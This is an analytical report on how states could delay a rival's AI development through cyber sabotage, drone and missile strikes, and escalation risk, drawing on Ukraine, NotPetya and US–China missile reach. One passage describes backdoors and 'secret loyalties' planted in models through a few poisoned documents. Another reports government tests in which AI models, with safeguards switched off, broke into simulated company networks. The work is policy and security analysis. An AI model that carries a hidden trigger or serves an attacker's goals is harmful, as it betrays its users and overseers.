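An attacker could instead try to sabotage training without being noticed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. They point out that training runs vary unpredictably even without bugs, so a developer might blame a disappointing model on bad luck.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think a developer would notice most sabotage of this kind fairly easily. Developers record how well the model performs at each checkpoint, so damage to the weights shows up as a sudden drop in performance. Standard tests would also reveal a model that had become less capable. The developer could then return to the last good checkpoint, and would lose only a few days' work if it tested often.

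The two views are compatible if the amount of damage matters. Large losses are easy to notice, so sabotage has to be mild to stay hidden, and mild sabotage causes little delay. If an attacker secretly made all of a rival's chips 10 percent slower, a 90-day training run would take 100 days. If the rival's compute were doubling every year, the rival would reach each level of compute less than two months late, and the delay would not grow.

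There is no well-documented case of a state using a cyber attack to stop a frontier developer's AI effort. Banerjee and Aarne consider such attacks unlikely while AI is not yet essential to making weapons, but plausible in the near future. They also think a state might well tamper with training software, especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China.

### Shutting down computers, power or factories

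An open attack stops work at once, and the victim usually knows within minutes or hours that it has been attacked.

| Case | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers of three power companies | One to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity consumption | About an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers at companies around the world, after malware spread from Ukraine | About ten days at the shipping company Maersk, more than a month at some others |
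| TSMC, August 2018 | Chipmaking machines at several fabs | About three days |

In 2015 hackers remotely switched off power in parts of Ukraine, and crews went to the substations and switched it back on by hand. The control centers took months to recover fully, but customers had electricity in the meantime. Another attack cut power in Ukraine in 2016. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also meant to damage equipment as engineers restored the power, but this part of the attack failed.

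The two blackouts that hackers caused lasted less than a working day in total. In January 2026, after Russian missile and drone attacks, parts of Ukraine went without power for 17 hours a day or more. Russia has skilled hackers and strong reason to use them against Ukraine's grid, so its reliance on missiles and drones suggests that hacking alone could not cause lasting blackouts.

NotPetya is a better guide to what might happen to an AI developer, because it wiped ordinary company computers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, lists it among the most damaging attacks of the past decade to exploit software flaws. Maersk's chairman said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while staff kept about four-fifths of its trade moving by hand. The drug maker Merck recovered more slowly and had still not resumed bulk production of its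 active ingredients a month after the attack. An AI training cluster has more machines than Maersk had, but they are nearly identical, so engineers could probably reinstall their software faster once they had a clean copy.

The TSMC case was an accident. Staff connected a new machine to the network before checking it for viruses, and the infection spread. TSMC had 80 percent of the affected machines running again within two days and expected to lose about 3 percent of that quarter's revenue. A deliberate attack could be worse, particularly if it ruined the wafers in production, because a leading-edge fab needs about three months to finish new ones.

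### Why the outages end

These attacks left almost all the equipment intact. Recovery meant cleaning and reinstalling software, which the owner can do itself, whereas a manufacturer has to replace a burned transformer or chip. Backups make recovery much faster. An owner can also limit the damage by disconnecting infected systems, if somebody reacts in time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which testers from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attacked a water facility and a government organization. They got into both. The water facility quickly isolated them, while the government organization failed to act on its own alerts.

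An attack also reveals the weakness it used. The victim and everyone else who runs the same software then fix it, so the attacker needs a new way in for the next attempt. Banerjee and Aarne note that even states have a limited supply of undiscovered flaws and may not want to use them on lesser targets. Delaney counts an attack as significant if it causes a delay of at least six months. An attacker who caused two-week outages would have to succeed 13 times in a row to do that, against a victim that was more alert each time.

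The same problem weakens cyber attack as a deterrent. A state that proved it had access to a rival's network would probably lose that access within days.

### Damage to machines and damage to trust

An attack that broke machines would have longer-lasting effects. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the cooling and power systems of data centers as possible targets. Servers normally shut themselves down when they overheat, which protects the chips, but a large transformer can take two to four years to replace if the buyer waits its normal turn in the queue. There is no public record of a cyber attack that destroyed large grid equipment. If one did, the outage would resemble one caused by a missile strike, and the victim would recover in the same way.

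Doubts about whether a model can be trusted could set a developer back more than broken software would. Banerjee and Aarne worry about backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only in certain situations, such as writing insecure code when the user seems to be an American agency. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the backdoor is triggered. In experiments they cite, a small number of corrupted documents was enough to plant one, and larger models did not need more. Banerjee and Aarne are even more concerned about models with "secret loyalties", which would pursue an attacker's goals on their own initiative, though the two think current models can't do this.

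Their report opens with a fictional example set in 2028. Chinese intelligence corrupts an American coding model that writes much of the country's new software. The developer finds out only nine months later, and companies and agencies have to rewrite years of work because they can't tell which code is safe.

A smaller version of this could happen inside an AI company. If a developer learned that an intruder had been able to alter its training data for an unknown period, it would not know which of its saved models to trust. It might have to check the data, retrain, and review any code the suspect model had written, including code for its successor. Retraining would be manageable, since the final run uses a fairly small share of a developer's R&D compute, but finding a clean starting point could take longer.

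An attacker might cause some of this delay just by leaving signs of an intrusion, or by claiming one. A cautious developer would stop to investigate, while one in a desperate race might carry on, so the delay would depend largely on how much risk the victim would accept. A few months seems a reasonable guess, but there is no real case to check it against. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a formal model of how one state could degrade another's chips, electricity, water and skilled workforce, but it gives no numbers for the resulting delay and leaves poisoned data for later work.

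### AI models as attackers

The argument that attackers run out of ways in was stronger when experts needed weeks to find each one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can do this work by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take people an estimated 20 hours, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second network built around industrial control systems. No one was defending either network.

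AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and so looks more like an AI developer. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant any route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

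The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error let them start further inside the network than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. It ran automated protection software, but no security team was watching or responding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

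The goal of the test matters even more for an attacker who wants to stop an AI effort. The models had to gain control of the research computers but did not have to break anything or keep it broken, so the result does not show how long a victim would need to recover. The industrial network was also a simulation, with no real machines to damage. None of these tests shows that an AI model could do lasting physical damage to a defended site.

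However, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks. It also estimates that openly available models are four to six months behind the best ones, according to Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, so anyone might have similar abilities in 2027.

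AI-powered attacks have already disrupted governments. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent targets. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Many older attacks lasted about as long. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states.

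Cheap AI attackers would probably make attacks more frequent before making them last longer. If finding a new way in costs a few hundred dollars, repairing the old one protects the victim for less time, and a long series of outages becomes more realistic. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. Frontier developers are unusually well placed to do this because they have their best models months before anyone else.

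### Security at AI developers

The usual measure of AI developers' security is the five-level scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND. The lowest level stops amateurs, and the highest stops top-priority operations by the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne write that developers have not fully adopted the framework. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its security to a standard that covered most criminals and other non-state attackers but expressly excluded state programs that specifically target the company. No leading developer has publicly shown that it meets RAND's highest level.

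RAND's security levels concern the theft of weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering, and they think companies already have strong commercial reasons to keep their systems running. That is true of the services customers pay for, but customers hardly notice when a training cluster stops, so developers have less commercial reason to prepare their research for a state that attacks several sites at once.

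Banerjee and Aarne propose strict limits on who can reach the training systems, tamper-proof logs, and programs to detect disloyal insiders. Digital signatures on saved models would reveal whether someone had swapped the weights, and records of where the training data came from would help a developer find a clean starting point after an intrusion. They also want American intelligence agencies to test developers' defenses with authorized attacks, and they want a federal center where developers and agencies can share warnings. Executives need monitoring too, because they can often override security controls.

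Some protections help only after an attack has succeeded. The NCSC advises organizations to keep tested backups, practice their response, and make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. A developer that kept offline copies of its weights, code and data could recover from a wiping attack like NotPetya in roughly the time needed to reinstall its machines.

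### Would strong security invite missiles?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to consider physical attacks on data centers if hacking fails. They recommend that states get better at hacking AI projects so that bombing is unnecessary. By this reasoning, if a developer shut out every hacker, a frightened rival would have to either accept the developer's success or attack it by force.

A state willing to hack a data center will not necessarily bomb it. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen judge that the vast majority of cyber operations, even disruptive ones, would probably fall below the legal threshold for a use of force. They also conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defense against it. On this view,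 a missile strike on a Chinese data center would be illegal, while some kinds of cyber sabotage might not be. A strike would also be much harder to deny and more likely to bring retaliation.

Strong security hides which cluster is running the feared project, so a rival still considering force would have to hit more sites with less confidence. But it also hides any evidence that the project is harmless, so the rival may assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections as a remedy, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. Leaving the networks open to spies would be a poor substitute, because criminals and terrorists could steal the model weights as well.

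## What do Ukraine's long-range drone strikes on refineries and air bases show?

Ukraine has used long-range drones to strike Russia's oil refineries. By late November 2026 the strikes had roughly halved the amount of oil those refineries processed. Output had largely recovered when earlier waves of attacks slackened, so Ukraine has had to hit the same plants repeatedly. The campaign suggests that cheap weapons can get through to large AI sites, but that a few strikes would probably not disable a rival's AI effort for long.

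### The refinery campaign

The Insider's *Refineries in the crosshairs* (2025) counts 24 Ukrainian attacks in 2024 on 15 Russian refineries and other oil and gas plants, nearly half of them within 500 kilometers of the border. Ukraine made at least 18 successful attacks in the first three months of 2025, then paused until the end of June under a moratorium the United States had arranged. Between July and October it hit 27 plants. Most of the 2025 targets were more than 500 kilometers from the border.

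The drones also flew farther each year. Business Day's *Russia using spare capacity to counter drone strikes* (2025) reports attacks up to 2,000 kilometers inside Russia in the second half of 2025. In July 2026 drones hit the country's largest refinery, in Siberia, more than 2,400 kilometers from the border, according to Rigzone's *Russian Refinery Runs Plunge to Lowest in More Than 2 Decades*. The same article cites a Bloomberg count of about 50 attacks in 100 days, on at least 24 of Russia's 34 large refineries. *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* (Aris, 2026) reports that Ukraine had hit all 30 major refineries by the end of July. The totals differ because analysts disagree about which refineries count as large.

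President Trump announced an energy ceasefire on October 11, 2026. Neither side confirmed it had agreed, but Ukraine's strikes decreased for about two weeks, according to Taralej's *Украинските дронове свиха с 45% преработката на петрол в Русия*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report. Ukraine then attacked almost daily. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) reports that by mid-November the drones had disrupted or halted 15 of Russia's 35 largest refineries.

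Russia keeps its refining statistics secret, so analysts estimate output from satellite images, tanker movements and industry sources. The Insider's *Russian oil refining expected to fall to multiyear low* (2026) gives the usual level as 5.3 to 5.5 million barrels a day. The table also draws on Vakulenko's *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Russia's oil refinery runs plunge to lowest in over two decades*.

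| Period | Oil refined, in million barrels a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | about 5.1 | Business Day |
| End of March 2026 | about 5.2 | Vakulenko |
| April and May 2026 | about 4.5, then briefly below 4 | Vakulenko |
| June 2026 | 3.8 to 4.1 | Rigzone, The Insider |
| July 2026 | 3.9 to 4.2 | Rigzone, The Insider |
| Late October 2026 | about 5 | Meduza |
| Mid-November 2026 | about 3 | Meduza |
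| Late November 2026 | 2.6 to 2.7 | Hindustan Times |

The recovery in October is as informative as the fall in November. Russia refined about a quarter less oil than usual over the summer, and two weeks with fewer strikes were enough to bring output close to normal, although earlier repairs must have contributed.

### Repairs and repeated strikes

Repairs were quick at first. One large refinery that several drones hit in mid-August 2025 was fully working again within 11 days. That autumn, industry sources told Reuters that most damaged units restarted within weeks. One reason is that the drones' warheads are small. According to *How effective are Ukraine's drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?* (Aris, 2026), long flights leave so little weight for explosives that a drone can start a large fire but cannot destroy a refinery.

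Some outages in 2026 lasted much longer. A Moscow refinery that Ukraine struck in June was shut until September, according to Enikos' *Πώς η Ουκρανία χρησιμοποιεί στοχευμένες επιθέσεις με drones*, which summarizes a Washington Post analysis. Ukraine's Ministry of Defense says the most complex equipment takes six to eight months to restore (UA.News' *Ukraine has reduced oil refining in Russia by 30%* (2026)). The ministry has an interest in making the damage sound lasting, but independent evidence also suggests that some of it is. A Financial Times investigation from the summer, summarized by Pitsuriak (2026) in *FT*, found that eight refineries had fully resumed work after attacks, 11 were running in part and seven were idle.

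The Financial Times also cited a study of night-time light at and around 29 refineries. After a first strike, light within a kilometer of the plant fell by about 30 percent, and at plants hit in 2025 the effect lasted 13 months. Light is an imperfect measure of output, since operators might keep the lights off to make a refinery harder to find. According to another summary of the article, Glavnoe's *FT*, strikes on military sites and ordinary fuel depots had no comparable effect, which makes a general blackout a less likely explanation for the dimming.

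Ukraine prolonged outages by striking the same refineries repeatedly. In February 2025 a drone damaged a unit at one refinery, and another hit the same plant two weeks later, when repairs were nearly complete. According to EA WorldView (2026), Ukraine had struck that refinery 11 times by May 2026, out of 158 refinery strikes since the full-scale invasion began. Vakulenko says Ukraine had attacked another refinery 15 times by June. He also says emergency repairs and repeated heating and cooling weaken the equipment, so a plant may become harder to restart each time.

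Ukraine hit nine refineries in two weeks, including the five largest. Vakulenko thought it would still have to repeat attacks on that scale every two or three weeks for several months to create serious, lasting supply problems (UA.News' *In two weeks, Ukraine bombed half of Russia's gasoline production facilities*).

### Why the damage figures disagree

Estimates of the damage from the same wave of attacks can differ by a factor of six because they measure different things. In August and September 2025 Ukraine hit 16 refineries with 38 percent of Russia's refining capacity, and some news outlets reported that Russia had lost that entire 38 percent. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?*, calls this figure an upper limit that would be right only if every strike had shut down an entire plant and nobody had repaired anything. Reuters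 calculated that idle capacity peaked at 20 percent that autumn, including plants closed for planned maintenance. The amount of oil refined fell by only 6 percent from a year earlier.

Output fell less than capacity because Russia had spare refining units. It could nominally refine 327 million tons a year but processed at most 270 million, so at least a sixth of its capacity was normally idle. Companies restarted old units both at plants that drones had hit and at other plants.

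By November 2026 much of that cushion had gone. The refineries that Ukraine had hit since late October accounted for about 54 percent of national capacity, and daily refining had fallen by 45 percent. President Zelensky said on November 15 that 55 percent of Russia's capacity was offline, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian strikes cut Russian oil refinery processing by 45%, Reuters reports*. He was probably counting the full capacity of every refinery hit, including any part still running, since his figure nearly matches their total.

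The 45 percent fall also depends on its starting point, late October, when refining had just recovered. Over the first weeks of November, output averaged only 5 to 10 percent below its September and October level. It kept falling after that. For the full month, Russia produced 24 percent less gasoline per day than in October, according to *Ukrainian drone attacks slash Russian petrol production by 24%* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail.

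The strikes left Russian gasoline production about 20 percent short of demand in November, according to Reuters. UA.News' *A record gasoline shortage has emerged in Russia* reports that a RAND analyst put the gap at 43 percent, but that figure seems to reflect the refineries still working near the end of the month.

To know how far a strike has set a rival back, an attacker needs to know how much output fell, which is the hardest figure to obtain. Analysts still disagree about it for refineries, even though the fires are visible from space and the oil arrives by pipeline, rail or ship. The output of an AI cluster is much harder to observe.

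### How Russia adapted

Russia also protected fuel supplies for its drivers by restricting exports of gasoline and jet fuel, and then most exports of diesel. It normally exports more than half of the oil products it makes. Refineries postponed maintenance, and the government let them sell lower-standard gasoline. In November 2026 Russia imported about 500,000 tons of fuel, mostly gasoline, which covered most of a shortfall of roughly 600,000 tons. Some regions rationed sales by license plate number.

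These measures spread the damage without removing it. Several regions ran short of gasoline in the autumn of 2025, and by the summer of 2026 drivers in many parts of the country were waiting hours in line. Ukraine had hoped that raising the cost of the war would make Russia stop it, but Russia had not. A threat to AI infrastructure might work better if the attacker demanded something smaller, such as inspections, although a state that thought superintelligence was close might be even less willing to give way.

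Russian air defenses stopped most of the drones, but not enough to protect the refineries. Vakulenko estimates that about 10 percent of FP-1 drones, one of Ukraine's main long-range types, reach their targets, though some of the others presumably crash or lose their way rather than being shot down. Ukraine's drones reached the Moscow refinery twice within a week in June 2026, despite the heavy defenses around the capital. Russia has too many refineries to defend them all well, and Ukraine can redirect its drones to a poorly defended plant faster than Russia can move its air defenses. Some refineries have put up nets and improvised covers.

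An FP-1 drone costs about $55,000. If one in ten arrives, each hit costs Ukraine about $550,000, plus planning and intelligence. That is a small price for damaging a refinery, and tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the largest AI sites cost.

### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025, depended on surprise rather than repeated strikes. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near the bases where Russia kept its long-range bombers. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the SBU targeted five bases and hit aircraft at four. The attempt on the fifth failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

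The claimed losses were far larger than those that outsiders could confirm:

| Who made the estimate | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's General Staff | 41 hit |
| The Insider, from drone footage | up to 23 destroyed or damaged |
| The Insider, from satellite images | 15 destroyed |
| OSW | 12 bombers destroyed or damaged |
| American officials | 11 bombers destroyed |

The General Staff's figure comes from The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's General Staff confirms striking 41 Russian bombers*, and the others from The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*, OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025) and bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). The independent counts are between about a quarter and a little over half of the official one, though the estimates do not all cover the same types of aircraft and satellite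 images can miss serious damage. The SBU's chief said the operation had eliminated 34 percent of Russia's cruise missile carriers. OSW could confirm damage to nearly 10 percent of the strike potential of Russia's strategic aviation.

The loss still hurt Russia because it no longer builds either of the two bomber types that OSW counted. But an AI developer that lost a tenth of its chips could replace them with better ones, and in a fast-growing industry that would take only a month or two of new deliveries.

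Spiderweb is the more worrying precedent for anyone who relies on distance for protection, since drones launched nearby don't need a long range. But it took more than a year and a half to prepare, according to the Ukrainian security service's own account, *June 1, 2025*. At the recent pace of growth, today's largest AI site is about six times the size of the largest one 18 months ago. Planners would have to keep changing targets as new sites opened, and each change would add to the risk of discovery. A second, similar attack would also be much harder, since the victim would be looking for it.

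### How far refineries resemble AI sites

Russia has 35 large refineries, a number comparable to the roughly 18 to 70 sites that may hold half of American compute. Refineries and data centers are both large, fixed and easy to find. Ukraine disrupted 15 refineries in about three weeks of nearly daily attacks, after spending more than two years building up its supply of drones and learning what worked. An attacker trying to stop a project that was months from success would already need that ability.

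Refineries are probably more vulnerable than data centers to a small warhead because they are full of fuel. A modest explosion can start a fire that does most of the damage. A data center has diesel tanks and batteries but much less to burn, and a very large one consists of several buildings, so a single drone might ruin one hall and leave the rest running. But the contents of a data center are more delicate. Smoke or water can ruin chips that the explosion missed, and burned processors need replacing, whereas engineers can often patch a refinery with parts from another unit.

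AI developers have little idle capacity, because chips lose value so quickly that leaving them unused is expensive. They could divert compute from serving customers to research, much as Russia could divert fuel from exports to domestic use. The gasoline shortage suggests a limit to this buffer. Russia made almost twice as much diesel as it needed but only 16 percent more gasoline, so it ran short of gasoline while it still had diesel to sell. Similarly, a developer might have plenty of compute in total but only one or two clusters large enough for its next big training run. Losing a large cluster would be harder to make up for than losing a large refinery, because ten small clusters are a poor substitute for one large one, while gasoline is the same whatever the size of the refinery.

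Yandex says it moved its supercomputers out of danger, which is impossible with a refinery. Russia's refining industry was also barely growing, so repairs could at best restore it to its previous level. A fast-growing AI industry would make up for a similar loss within months if it had buildings and power for new chips.

Western companies modernized most Russian refineries, and sanctions now make Western spare parts hard to get, so operators make their own, buy from China or strip parts from other equipment. Chinese developers would have the same difficulty replacing Nvidia chips. Destroying a given number of foreign chips would therefore probably set China back longer than the United States, which can buy new ones freely as long as the fabs in Taiwan keep working.

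The greatest difference is political. Ukraine and Russia were already at war, so another night of drone strikes changed little. The United States and China are at peace, and the first strike on a data center might start a war. Later strikes would face a rival that was on alert and hitting back. If the strikes had to continue for months, as Vakulenko thinks they must for refineries, the attacker would be choosing a long war to delay an AI project. The United States and China are also separated by an ocean, while Ukraine and Russia share a border. Whether either country could reach the other's sites in sufficient strength is a separate question.

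Outside pressure could interrupt such a campaign as well. Ukraine suspended its attacks for three months in 2025 under an American-brokered moratorium, and the attacks slowed again in October 2026 while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop. A war between the two largest economies would bring much stronger demands for a ceasefire. A pause of a few weeks let Russia restart refineries, and a similar pause would let an AI developer move chips, repair power lines and disperse its work.

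## Could the United States or China reach the other's AI sites with conventional weapons?

The United States and China can each reach the other's territory with conventional weapons, but the United States could probably hit far more AI sites in China than China could hit in the United States. Neither could destroy most of its rival's compute this way without a serious risk of nuclear war. AI sites in third countries are easier to reach and less dangerous to attack.

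### China's reach

China can now hit part of the American mainland with a conventional missile. In its 2025 annual report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon confirmed that China had fielded the DF-27, a conventional intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with an estimated range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. In *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, Erickson (2025) of the US Naval War College calls China the first country publicly known to have such a weapon in service.

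At its maximum range, the DF-27 can reach Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the US mainland. But Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa, which together have 37 of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list, are all more than 8,000 kilometers from the nearest point in China. If the Pentagon's estimate of the missile's range is right, much of America's AI infrastructure is out of its reach.

China built most of its missiles for targets closer than the United States. Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), gave Congress these approximate figures for 2025. The ranges are the usual definitions of each class.

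| Type of missile | Usual range | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | under 1,000 km | 900 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,000 to 3,000 km | 1,300 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 3,000 to 5,500 km | 550 |
| Intercontinental ballistic | over 5,500 km | 400 |
| Ground-launched cruise | varies | 300 |

Nearly nine-tenths of China's ballistic missiles cannot reach the US mainland, which is almost 7,000 kilometers from China at the closest point. Erickson explains that a 1987 treaty barred Washington and Moscow from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. China had not signed the treaty, and it built the world's largest conventional arsenal in that range. Adams's count of 400 Chinese ICBMs includes nuclear missiles, so the number of DF-27s must be much smaller.

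China could also reach the United States with cruise missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025) reports that China is beginning to field missiles that could hit Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast, and projects that China and Russia will each have 5,000 land-attack cruise missiles by 2035. To use them against the mainland, Chinese ships, submarines or aircraft would have to cross most of the Pacific. Adams notes that a Chinese aircraft carrier sailed east of Guam for the first time in June 2025, and Guam is more than 9,000 kilometers from California. The Pentagon's preface, available in Small Wars Journal's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says China's military is currently focused on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula.

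China's reach is growing, though. The Pentagon expects it to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, against America's 11, according to Air Force Times (2025). Kim and Colby (2023), in *No Sanctuary*, warned that even a small, well-targeted Chinese strike on an unprepared United States could be devastating. They were mainly worried about America's ability to fight a war. A strike could disrupt that for a few critical weeks and still hardly delay AI development, because American developers could keep working at the surviving sites.

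### America's reach

The United States has no conventional ICBM in service, but it has long-range bombers, submarines that carry cruise missiles, and bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam. In June 2025 seven American B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iranian nuclear sites and returned home without landing. China has never carried out a comparable attack and has no bases near the United States from which to support one.

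Iran was a much easier target than China would be. Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defenses. China has a dense network of radars, fighters and long-range anti-aircraft missiles. It also has a policy of moving data centers to inland provinces, so aircraft might have to cross a thousand kilometers or more of defended territory to reach some of them. The United States has only about 20 B-2s. Its other aircraft would need tankers, as well as nearby bases or carriers, which would be within range of some of China's 1,850 medium- and intermediate-range missiles.

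American weapons stocks are another limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) judges that the American arsenal is depleted and can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If so, the United States would also struggle to find enough weapons for a long campaign against AI sites, particularly since that campaign might start a war in which it needed the same weapons to defend its forces in the Pacific.

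The United States is still better able than China to reach the other's AI sites with conventional weapons. It has several proven ways to strike at long range, while China has a few new ones that reach only part of the United States. China would also have more to hit, because the United States has five to seven times as much compute, spread over more large sites. Although China is less able to strike, it has the stronger motive as long as it trails in AI. Delaney assumes, for simplicity, that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging.

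*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looks at how artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the paper's lead author, Jacob Stokes, discusses what the United States might do if China were about to develop it first. He puts sabotage and cyberattack ahead of bombing, which he calls the most dangerous option.

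### Missile and air defenses

Distance protects American AI sites better than missile defense does. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that can hit an ICBM in flight, but they are meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. In 2025, Pentagon official Andrea Yaffe told the Senate that President Trump had ordered a new shield against "any foreign aerial attack on the homeland", which the administration calls Golden Dome. Adams thinks China and Russia are probably working on ways to defeat it. Some Chinese missiles can also maneuver in flight, which lets them approach from unexpected directions and, Erickson notes, exploit gaps in radar coverage.

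Partial missile defenses would help more against conventional missiles than against nuclear ones. One nuclear warhead that gets through can destroy a city center, while an attacker with conventional warheads may need several hits to wreck one large AI campus and would have to do the same at dozens of others. If defenses stopped half of the missiles, the attacker would need about twice as many to do the same damage. China has few conventional missiles that can reach the US mainland, so it would struggle to make up for those losses.

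Growing missile arsenals could eventually overwhelm the defenses. Army Recognition's *Missile threats against the U.S. to quintuple by 2035* reports that American intelligence agencies expect the number of missiles threatening the United States to rise from more than 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035. That total includes several countries' nuclear missiles, so it overstates the conventional threat to data centers.

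### Attacks from inside the country

An attacker could get around both distance and missile defenses by operating from inside the target country, as Ukraine did when it launched drones from trucks near Russian air bases. Adams expects drones to pose a growing threat to the American homeland, including its infrastructure. Many drones are cheap and easy to adapt, and it can be hard to tell what their operators intend.

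Covert attacks are probably China's best chance of damaging a site deep inside the United States without nuclear weapons, but they would be hard to repeat, as in Ukraine's case. Attacking many sites on the same day would require secret preparation by many people, any of whom might give the operation away. The United States would face the same limits and would also have to work under the Chinese state's heavy surveillance.

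Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to deter its rival. A developer that cannot tell an attack from an accident, or does not know who was responsible, has no reason to give in to anybody's demands. If the attacker claims responsibility, it loses its main protection against retaliation.

### The risk of nuclear war

A country under attack cannot tell from a ballistic missile's flight whether it carries a nuclear warhead. An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders might have to decide how to respond before they know. Delaney notes that China seems unable to use two of its established long-range missiles, the DF-41 and the DF-5B, in a strike that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear. He thinks this might make China especially reluctant to use them.

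The DF-27 only partly solves the problem. It has a conventional version, but the Pentagon has said it may carry nuclear warheads too, and Erickson warns that such dual-purpose missiles could be dangerously misread in a crisis. Talks on reducing the risks from China's missiles might have produced agreed ways to tell the two versions apart, but China has so far refused to hold sustained ones.

American strikes on China could cause the same confusion, since B-2s can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. The Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to detect incoming missiles and launch its own before they land. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the Pentagon's judgment that China probably made progress on this in 2024. With that ability, China would have less time to find out what was coming before deciding whether to launch. An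 attack deep inside the country might also damage radars and command posts that protect its nuclear forces, so Chinese leaders might think the United States was trying to disarm them.

Even if nobody mistook conventional warheads for nuclear ones, a strike on either country's homeland would invite retaliation in kind. China could also hurt American AI development without striking the United States, by hitting the fabs in Taiwan that make most American AI chips, although it would lose chips of its own. When CNAS published its report, *Military strikes on China's data centers?* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons.

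Both dangers grow with the size of the strike. An attacker that hit one data center might convince its rival that it had a single, limited aim. But the five largest American sites probably hold a little under a fifth of the country's compute, so destroying all five would leave American developers with most of what they had. To destroy half of the country's compute, an attacker would have to hit between 18 and 70 sites. A rival that saw missiles heading for dozens of places at once would have good reason to think a general war had begun.

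### The ladder of actions

Delaney lists six kinds of attack that China might use to slow American AI development, in rising order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. Physical sabotage of data centers that outsiders cannot trace to China
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
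6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a huge area

Delaney thinks the upper steps are less likely mainly because China would fear retaliation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. Because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, Americans might see an attack on it as more hostile than China intended. States routinely hack each other, but bombing another great power's civilian AI projects would break with all recent practice. He adds that there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify force. China might also prefer to copy American advances instead of attacking.

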